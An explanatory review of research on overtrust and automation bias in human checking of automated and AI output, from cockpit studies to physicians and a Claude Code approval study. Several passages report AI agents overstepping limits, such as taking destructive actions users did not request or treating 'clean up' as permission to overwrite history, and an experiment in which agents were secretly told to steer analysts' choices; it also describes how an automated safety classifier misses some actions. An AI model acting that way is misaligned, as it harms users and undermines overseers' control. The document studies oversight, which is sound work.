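# Overtrust in automated outputs and how organisations' descriptions of AI affect human review

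## What are overtrust and human review?

Overtrust means trusting an automated system more than its reliability on the task warrants. It causes most of its harm in human review, where a person checks a system's output before anyone uses it or it takes effect. A reviewer who trusts the system too much may pass errors they had the knowledge to catch. Researchers in aviation and industrial control have studied this problem since at least the 1980s. It now also occurs in offices, where AI systems write budgets, job descriptions and computer code for staff to approve. Managers there describe these systems variously as tools, colleagues or substitutes for staff.

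Suppose an AI system writes a department's annual budget and makes one mistake, including a software licence that the department cancelled in the spring. Suppose first that the manager receives the budget as a draft, meaning output that the organisation expects someone to examine and change. She compares it line by line with last year's accounts, asks a colleague about a travel figure and removes the licence. The organisation doesn't use the budget until she has finished, even if she is away for a week.

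Now suppose the same file arrives as an approved action, meaning output that takes effect unless someone objects. On Tuesday the manager gets a one-page summary and a note that the budget will load into the accounting system on Friday. She sees a total close to last year's and closes the message. To catch the licence, she would have had to open the full file unprompted, find the line and delay Friday's load for everyone else. She knows as much as she did before, but if she does nothing, the budget now goes through with the licence fee in it, whereas before it would only have been delayed.

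Many arrangements fall somewhere in between. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented finance department with an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text) called Heath Ledger. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and prepares a packet with a recommendation to approve, reject or hold. It can schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run by itself, but a human manager must sign before any money leaves, so nothing is paid if the manager does nothing. Yet the packet arrives finished, and a manager who signs forty of them without opening them is treating them much like actions already approved.

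### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on trust in people and machines, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour, which in the budget example is signing. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention as far as circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability can all interfere with this process. For example, a manager may sign a budget she doesn't much trust because it is due at five o'clock. Overreliance, which means accepting wrong output, can result from overtrust but doesn't prove it.

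An experiment with 80 students shows how far apart the two can drift. Skitka, in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, had them fly simulated flights, watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka's team told those students that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. The aid was right 94% of the time; asked afterwards, the students put it at about 82%. On that measure they undertrusted it, meaning that they trusted it less than its reliability warranted. They still followed the aid against the gauges about four times out of six. (The estimates came after the flights, so they may not capture what the students felt with a hand on the button.)

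Lee and See call the match between trust and a system's actual capabilities "calibration". Too much or too little trust causes problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

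Trust has to match reliability task by task. Imagine that the budget system gets 999 sums in 1,000 right but only 80 staffing forecasts in 100. A manager with a single overall impression, say that it is "about 95% right", will spend time rechecking the sums and then accept forecasts of which one in five is wrong. She undertrusts the arithmetic and overtrusts the forecasts in the same document. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. They add that trust should also follow changes in reliability over time, for instance when a new situation makes a previously dependable system less so, and that it should change by a sensible amount when reliability changes.

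People adjust how they use an automated aid's advice to some extent, depending on how reliable the aid is. *Automated decision aids: When are they advisors and when do they take control of human decision making?* reports an experiment that used choices and response times to estimate how people took in a machine's advice. Its model assumes that people accumulate evidence until they have enough to decide. Participants mostly treated an unreliable aid's advice as a second opinion, but they counted a reliable aid's advice directly as evidence, and those who trusted the aid more tended to do so more. Relying more on a better aid is sensible, but it also means that the aid's rare mistakes affect the final decision more directly.

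### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other evidence or one's own judgement. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of carefully seeking and processing information. They divided the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission.

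A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the pilots were reminded that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alert system then falsely reported a fire, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine.

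An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. In Skitka's experiment, the aid gave no alert for six events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, while students who had only the gauges missed 0.18, so ordinary inattention alone does not explain the misses. But the students with the aid did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so an aid can create a new kind of error and still be worth having.

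The cancelled licence could lead to either error. The manager makes an error of commission if she agrees with the AI system's recommendation to renew it even though the cancellation notice is in her inbox. It would be an error of omission if the system left the licence off a list of items needing attention and she checked only that list.

Complacency is the related problem of watching a system too little because it has seemed to work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that operators stop monitoring effectively when the equipment has run acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are.

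Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) report that some researchers separate them by their causes, while others see the same lapses of attention and judgement behind both. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably, but the distinction seems useful for designing a review process. A complacent manager never opens last year's accounts, whereas a biased one may open them, see that they contradict the AI system, and side with the system anyway. Requiring her to open the accounts won't help much in that case.

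### Where the ideas came from

Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. To notice a fault, the operator has to know what correct behaviour would look like at that moment, which in a complex process takes special training or special displays. The computer also weighs more factors, and faster, than any person can, so nobody can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it uses human judgement to test a computer that may have been brought in because human judgement wasn't good enough.

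The paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and in its strict form it applies to fast decisions that follow fully specified rules. Reviewing a budget is a more hopeful case, because the manager has days to look at it and may know about a cancelled licence that the AI system has no record of. Bainbridge's objection is hard to answer when the reviewer has no extra time or information.

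Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied much of the vocabulary. They define misuse as overreliance on automation, including failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse as neglect of automation that would have helped. They say disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which designers make more likely when they ignore how rare the problem they want to detect is. Suppose a checking system flags 95% of fraudulent invoices and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, and one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent. Out of 100,000 invoices, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 1,998. Fewer than one flag in twenty is real, so a clerk may learn from experience to click past them.

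Parasuraman and Riley used a further category, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate functions without considering the effect on the people who remain. Those people are left with whatever tasks were not automated. In this category, whoever set up the work is partly responsible for poor review.

Researchers in the 1990s tested these concerns in cockpit studies by counting errors. In parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used automated aids checked them more and made fewer errors. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable they held pilots, in *Automation Bias*, performance did not change significantly. It differed only when they later sorted the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. The study can't show whether feeling accountable makes pilots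 check, or whether conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check. It does show that imposing a demand on people is different from getting them to internalise it, which is a problem for anyone hoping to change review by changing what leaders say.

### How organisations describe AI

Organisational framing is how an organisation describes an AI system to its staff, in speech, job titles, charts and rules. Replacement framing presents AI as doing the work instead of staff, and augmentation framing presents it as helping staff do the work. AI employee framing presents the system as a member of staff, with a name, a role or a place on the organisation chart.

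Real cases can be harder to categorise. *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win in the Long Run* (De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer, 2026) contrasts two business leaders. Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block laid off more than 4,000 people, nearly half the workforce, and wrote to shareholders that AI tools had changed what it means to run a company. This is clearly replacement framing. Micha Kaufman of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, told employees in a letter that AI was "coming for your jobs". An employee who had read only the letter might reasonably have taken it as replacement framing too. However, Kaufman announced no layoffs and said in an interview that AI would free people for judgement, taste and strategy, so De Neve and colleagues treat him as choosing augmentation.

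An experiment by Wiles and colleagues provides a good example of AI employee framing. They gave finance managers identical budget documents containing planted errors, which are mistakes inserted so that researchers can count how many a reviewer finds. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool they had recently started using. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", who had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's chart. A third group read about a human employee called Alex. The AI employee wording presents the manager as the boss of the draft's author rather than as the author, so it changes whose work the draft appears to be as well as what the AI is called. It also leaves open whether ALEX-3 is there to help the finance team or to save the cost of the next hire, so AI employee framing can be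 combined with either of the other two framings.

What a leader says, what staff believe, and what the rules and software require are separate matters, and conflating them causes much confusion. Wiles and colleagues also surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Thirty-one percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its charts. At least 8% of the managers therefore reported that their leaders present AI this way but did not report that their organisation lists AI agents on its charts.

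Employees' beliefs about AI can also differ from what their organisation says about it. De Neve and colleagues surveyed 1,294 desk workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom in January 2026 and asked what their organisation was ultimately using AI for. Augmentation was the answer of 81% of senior leaders but only 53% of staff with no managerial role. Another 40% of those staff suspected that the aim was automation to cut costs. Only 44% of all respondents said their organisation had formally announced any AI plans, so many must have formed their views from something other than an announcement. The survey did not match workers with their own leaders or record what those leaders had said, so it shows that beliefs differ between levels of an organisation, but not that staff heard a promise and disbelieved it.

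Lee and See suggest where such beliefs might come from. Reputation, gossip and formal roles shape people's trust in someone they have never dealt with. For example, people trust an engineer partly because of the training and regulation behind the title. Trust suffers particularly badly when a manager's actions conflict with their stated intentions. If this carries over to machines, giving an AI system a job title could lead people to place some trust in it before they have seen its work, and layoffs could undermine a manager's assurance that AI will augment workers. Lee and See warned in 2004 that very little research had tested such influences on trust in automation.

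A firm's rules and software can give an AI system more or less authority than its description, or people's beliefs about it, would suggest. The AI system Heath Ledger has a job title and monthly performance reviews, but it cannot release a payment without a manager's signature. Another firm could call its system an assistant and let it pay every invoice that nobody challenges by Friday. Leaders usually choose the system, its name and the procedure around it together, so if reviewers at a firm with an "AI employee" miss a lot of errors, the name is only one possible cause. Wiles and colleagues therefore ran an experiment as well as a survey, changing the description while keeping the budgets and the reviewing task fixed.

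## How often do people approve automated output that is wrong?

A manager who approves 97% of an AI system's requests may be approving them with little checking, or she may be carefully checking a system that is nearly always right. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. A reviewer who refuses only those 30 approves 97% of the requests, but so does one who refuses 30 sound requests and approves every bad one.

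The approval rate limits how many bad requests a reviewer can have caught. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were bad and she refused only 30, she caught at most 30 of the 100. This calculation requires knowing how many requests were bad, which nobody knows in ordinary work because most of the errors that get through go unnoticed. Researchers solve this by planting errors, as Wiles and colleagues did in their budgets. They can then calculate a detection rate, the share of wrong items that the reviewer refuses or corrects. Ideally they also count how many sound items she refuses, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every error without telling wrong items from sound ones.

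### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a test of this kind on people supervising Claude Code, its AI agent for writing software. By default, Claude Code shows the user an approval prompt before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user allows or refuses that one action. Most of these commands are routine, but a few could delete a database or send private code to a public website.

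Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

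Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the command and 143 (13.6%) refused it. With a sample this large, chance would shift the result by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw one planted command, so this compares people who saw it early with different people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the command. Repetition probably wore down the testers' attention if the timing was random, but if those who got through 50 prompts were mostly people who already clicked through prompts quickly, some of the drop reflects that habit.

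Anthropic also tested the same commands with auto mode, an automated check in which a separate AI classifier blocks or allows each risky-looking action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate didn't fall in longer sessions. The company reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

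| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the check had missed, compared with about 15% of those it had blocked. The 5% figure rests on only six cases, though, and a person who saw only a handful of prompts a day might do much better than one who sees fifty in a sitting.

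There are good reasons to be cautious about the 13.6% figure. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they could not lose their own files, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Approving a command for that reason isn't quite overtrust. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

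Each tester got only one planted command, so the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. The first would be a reason for an employer to choose or train reviewers differently, and the second would be a reason to change the work. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands.

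The 89% block rate probably also overstates how well the check works in real use, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous and real ones can be subtler. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports a test of an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. The check missed 17% of them. Usually it had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to, for instance by treating a request to "clean up" some proposed code as permission to overwrite its history. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds it entirely plausible that the check works better than constant human approval, but points out that even an 89% block rate lets through 11% of harmful actions.

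Still, the measured detection rate was only 13.6%, so these problems would have to be very large for the true rate to be good. The study is decent evidence that people who approve a long run of commands, with little at stake for themselves, will miss most of the dangerous ones.

### Approvals in everyday use

Outside the experiment, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts, compared with 93% in March. The company takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish that.

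Claude Code can also present a plan of what it intends to do and ask for approval before starting. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for single commands. So users of this product don't simply accept whatever it proposes.

The contrast doesn't show that users review plans well or commands badly. A user may reject a plan that contains no error because she prefers another approach or has changed her mind about what she wants. Plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands do. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed stopping, flawless review of both could produce the same two numbers. Plans differ from command prompts in several other ways, any of which might explain the gap. A plan sets out a whole approach and is much closer to a draft that the user expects to change, while prompts for single commands can arrive dozens or hundreds of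 times a day, often in the middle of other work.

Users approve 97% of ordinary prompts and refuse 3%. Testers who had already seen 50 prompts refused 5% of the dangerous commands planted among them. If those testers also refused about 3% of ordinary commands, the content of a command made little difference to what they clicked. This comparison is only suggestive, because the users and the testers were different groups of people.

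The 97% also excludes prompts that users have turned off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts turned off. Presumably people mostly turn off the prompts they find routine. If so, the remaining prompts deserve more attention than average, which makes a 97% approval rate look a little worse.

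Anthropic also has some evidence about harm in real work. It had an AI model grade the damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the automated check. This difference may not come from the quality of review, because users chose which mode to work in, and people with delicate systems may well prefer to approve actions by hand. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all use.

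### Physicians and wrong advice

Physicians judging an AI system's medical advice did considerably better than the testers, at least when they already knew the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each physician first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physician judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer and could change their own. The researchers used CORA's own mistakes on questions with known answers rather than planting errors.

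In 48 cases, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%) and gave it up in the other 17. They had the knowledge to catch all 48 errors, because they had just given the right answer. Unlike the software testers, they also had that answer in front of them for comparison.

When physicians thought that at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%). When they thought that no source supported it, they kept their own in 23 of 25 (92%). The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because these judgements were not randomly assigned. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the source. The groups are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

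The physicians' overall accuracy nonetheless rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. As in Skitka's flight simulations, the aid introduced new errors but helped overall.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

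Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed set had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, accuracy on the three cases with bad advice would have fallen by about 29 points, from roughly 90% to roughly 62%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice could be larger. Because the trial had no untrained group, we can't tell whether the 20 hours of training helped, but physicians still made many errors after it.

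In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about whether the figure was above or below 25%. This low rate isn't evidence of strong resistance to wrong advice, because the 560 include every assessment where this error was impossible because the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. The physicians in the dermatology study gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when it was challenged, yet the same calculation gives them a rate of only 2.3% (17 of 736 decisions). The pathology experts switched from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times, so on this threshold the advice did slightly more harm than good.

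### What workers say about checking

Cawley (2026), in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, reported that only 24% of 2,000 UK workers surveyed said they verify the information AI gives them. In the same survey, which the polling firm Censuswide ran for O'Reilly, a company that sells technology training, 39% said they had acted on a bad answer. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG had earlier surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries. Desmarais (2025), in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it*, reported that most employees in that survey admitted to using AI results at work without checking the facts.

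Other surveys suggest nearly the opposite. Censuswide also polled 1,000 business decision-makers for the AI company UnlikelyAI. The recruitment news site Onrec summarised the result as UK employees spending almost as long checking AI as using it. Social Europe's *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers in which 77% said they review AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand. Boston 25 News' *Most workers say getting good work from AI takes as much effort* describes an October 2026 survey of 2,052 American workers who use AI at least weekly. Of these, 31.6% said they spend three hours or more a week training, overseeing, checking and fixing it.

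All of these people could be answering honestly. Someone might spend three hours reviewing one important report and then send forty AI-written emails unread. Reviewing AI-assisted work "more carefully" than other work isn't a high standard for someone who barely reads the other work. "Verify" could mean tracing every figure to its source or skimming the page for anything odd. The sponsors also have a stake in the results. A seller of training benefits if workers seem not to check, and an AI company can use complaints about checking to promote a more dependable product.

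Even a better-worded survey would have trouble measuring overreliance, because people can't report errors they never noticed. The 39% who say they acted on a bad answer include only those who found out. People can also check an output and still miss the error. All 910 testers who approved the dangerous command had been shown it, and each could have truthfully told a pollster that they personally approve the commands their AI agent runs.

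People may also misjudge how far an AI system has influenced them. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026. Fifty analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms, making four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly instructed the AI agents to argue for one option, picked at random. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agents had no influence. When analysts had already stated a preference, they switched 60% of the time if the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time if it agreed with them.

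Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one written answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. In the closing questionnaire, 52% of those who responded thought their final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. They may have been partly right, since the agent had less influence on the recommendation than on the choices of method. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* also notes that following a sound argument for a defensible option doesn't mean giving up one's judgement. The 86% measures influence and is not an error rate. But if analysts can't reliably say which arguments were their own, surveys that ask workers how much they rely on AI will be unreliable for the same reason.

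### Why the results range so widely

Detection rates in these experiments range from about 5% among testers late in a session to 92% among physicians who had the right answer and saw nothing in the sources to contradict it. That range is too wide for a single figure on how often people miss AI errors to be much use. The rates differ partly because the experiments measured different things, such as whether people refused a command or kept a diagnosis. The rest of the variation seems to depend on the reviewer and the conditions of the review.

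Experienced reviewers do better than inexperienced ones when automated output is wrong, but they still make many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of the images correctly and very experienced readers 45.5%. When it was right, both groups rated about 80% correctly. Engagement with the task may also matter. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less so that they could break the problem up and examine the agent's work.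 With only 20 participants, the study is better treated as a description of how experts work than as an estimate of how much expertise protects them from error.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned experts' correct judgements about 7% of the time, whether or not they were under time pressure. When this happened under time pressure, though, their estimates ended up further from the truth than when they were not hurried.

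People also behave differently when they have something to lose, so the 13.6% may not hold for people working on their own projects. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which members of the public answered hard questions with access to AI advice that was usually wrong. Participants almost stopped saying "I don't know". When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked for the advice less often and got more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI did. A developer with her own database at risk would probably refuse more dangerous commands than the testers did, but these experiments suggest she would still approve some.

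## Why do reviewers miss errors they could have caught?

A reviewer can miss an error because she doesn't check, or because she checks and fails to see it. A simple rule helps to explain why people don't check. Checking an output pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance of error, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss she expects to bear if it gets through, and c is the time and effort checking takes. The rule is only an illustration, since hardly anyone does this calculation, but it shows that trust, which mainly affects p, is one of several things that can stop a person from checking.

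Suppose a manager believes that 2% of the lines in an AI system's budget are wrong, that a check would catch 60% of the errors, and that each missed error would cause her 120 minutes of rework. In 1,000 lines she expects 20 errors. Checking every line would catch 12 of them and save 1,440 minutes, so a check is worth at most 1.44 minutes per line. If it takes three minutes, she is right to skip it. If she feels only half responsible for the rework, a check is worth 0.72 minutes to her, although a missed error still causes the organisation 120 minutes of rework.

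But her belief about p may be wrong. If the line is a staffing forecast and the system gets one forecast in five wrong, a three-minute check is worth 14.4 minutes, and she skips it because she assumes an error rate of 2%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) estimates the time lost to such mistakes with a model in which longer checks find more errors. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to put right if it escapes. If the AI errs more than about 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the extra escaped errors are counted. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, not people.

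Experiments show that people catch more of an AI's errors when checking is easier or being right pays more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports experiments in which online participants looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Participants accepted more of its wrong answers when the maze was larger and so harder to check. In the hardest mazes, they accepted fewer when the AI's proposed route was drawn on the maze, where they could see it pass through a wall. A written list of the same moves, which took more effort to follow, didn't help. In another experiment, with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

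Skipping a check can be rational even without overtrust, when the reviewer knows exactly how good the AI is. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple model. Suppose a person knows that they would be right 80% of the time working alone, that the AI is right 76% of the time, and that a wrong answer loses them ten minutes. Working alone would reduce the time lost to errors by 0.4 minutes on average. If it takes a minute of effort, the person is better off accepting the AI's answer, even though they are more accurate than the AI.

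### A run of correct outputs

A run of correct outputs lowers a reviewer's estimate of the chance of error, often by more than it should. An AI system that is wrong 2% of the time will produce 50 correct outputs in a row more than a third of the time. Even 50 careful checks that find no errors are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, and most users won't have done that many.

Reviewers may also count outputs they never checked as successes. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn whether an AI's answer is right only when they verify it, and otherwise get a noisier signal that leans towards optimism. In this model, checking less can make the AI seem more reliable, which gives users a reason to check even less. This is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding about people, but it fits the budget case. A manager who approves the cancelled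 software licence doesn't learn of the mistake until somebody notices the payment.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and some described checking AI output less closely once they trusted it. One had examined an AI system's work at first but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the experiment reported in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters in images on which a mock AI model had drawn boxes. As the boxes became more accurate, participants did better overall but also became more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter.

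### Rare errors and fading attention

When errors are rare, people also become worse at seeing them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In visual searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that this affects trained radiologists and airport security staff as well as students in laboratories. People may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence before calling something a target, or direct their eyes less well towards features a target would have.

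In the rule, rarity lowers d as well as p. Reviewers only partly choose this drop in d, because a person can intend to search carefully and still search badly. Earlier researchers tried making people wait before answering, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Neither removed the effect. Reading a budget differs from scanning an X-ray, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in budget reviews.

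Fewer errors can get through even when a reviewer's detection rate falls. If a better AI model cuts the errors in 1,000 outputs from 50 to 10, and the detection rate falls from 70% to 40%, six errors escape instead of 15. But a reviewer who adjusts her checking to the AI's error rate could cancel the improvement. In Lijo's model, the best policy lets errors through at a constant rate as the AI improves, so a better AI only saves the reviewer time until it is good enough to leave unchecked.

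Attention can also fade without the reviewer noticing. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that when really busy they might not realise they were checking less. Some interviewees did know, and another called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. The fall in refusals late in the Claude Code sessions could have come from deliberate clicking or from unnoticed lapses in attention.

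The same researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a silent defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some had evidence of it but misread it. The rule can't explain these misses, since the participants had already decided to check. They seem to have overestimated d, which would also have given them little reason to look again.

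### Finished drafts and fluent text

A finished draft gives the reviewer an answer before she has thought about the question. If the manager had to estimate next year's travel costs from scratch, she might start by counting trips. If she is shown a figure of £48,000, she asks herself whether it is reasonable. It probably is, but so are £40,000 and £55,000. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting value anchoring. It lowers d even if she spends as long on the check as she would have spent on her own estimate.

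In their review, Romeo and Conti describe experiments by Agudo and colleagues in which people judged whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Other studies in the review suggest that this happens because people who have seen a recommendation look for evidence that supports it. The manager who reads £48,000 will remember the conference in Lisbon that helps explain it, and may not think of the one that moved online.

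Fluent writing probably affects both p and d. When a person writes a budget carelessly, misspelt names and wrong totals tend to appear together, so tidiness is some evidence of accuracy. An AI system can write equally tidy prose whether its figures are right or wrong. A reader who still treats polish as a sign of care will set p too low, and she no longer sees the small slips that might have made her look closer.

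The evidence that polish makes errors harder to catch is mostly indirect. Romeo and Conti report that longer explanations tend to seem more plausible to readers. In three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people missed small but important errors when they reviewed an AI agent's work through a long display of its steps. A redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A direct test would vary the polish of a text while keeping its errors the same, and none of this research did that.

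### What happened when 2,784 people checked an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested several possible causes in one randomised experiment. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check ten figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

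The researchers varied three conditions independently. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Half the participants could win a 75 pence bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored everyone on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

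People who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. The requirement reduces what a reviewer gains from catching an error but doesn't add to c directly, because only someone who reports an error has to type. A participant with a vague doubt could avoid the work by clicking "correct". However, these participants also flagged fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Perhaps having to supply the right value made some people recheck the table and find that the AI's figure was right. Whether the requirement made review worse therefore depends on how much more harm a missed error does than a false alarm.

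The bonus had no meaningful effect, unlike the payments in the maze experiment, and one likely reason is that it was so small. A one-in-ten chance of 75 pence, spread over ten figures, is worth less than a penny per figure on average, whereas the maze solvers earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Holstein and colleagues found that it also matters what a bonus rewards. They paid 180 people to classify distorted images with AI advice. A bonus for solving an image independently, offered only where the AI had low confidence, raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people usually classify better than the AI. A flat bonus for solving any image independently slightly lowered accuracy on the same images, and some participants admitted going through the steps of solving an image only to collect the bonus.

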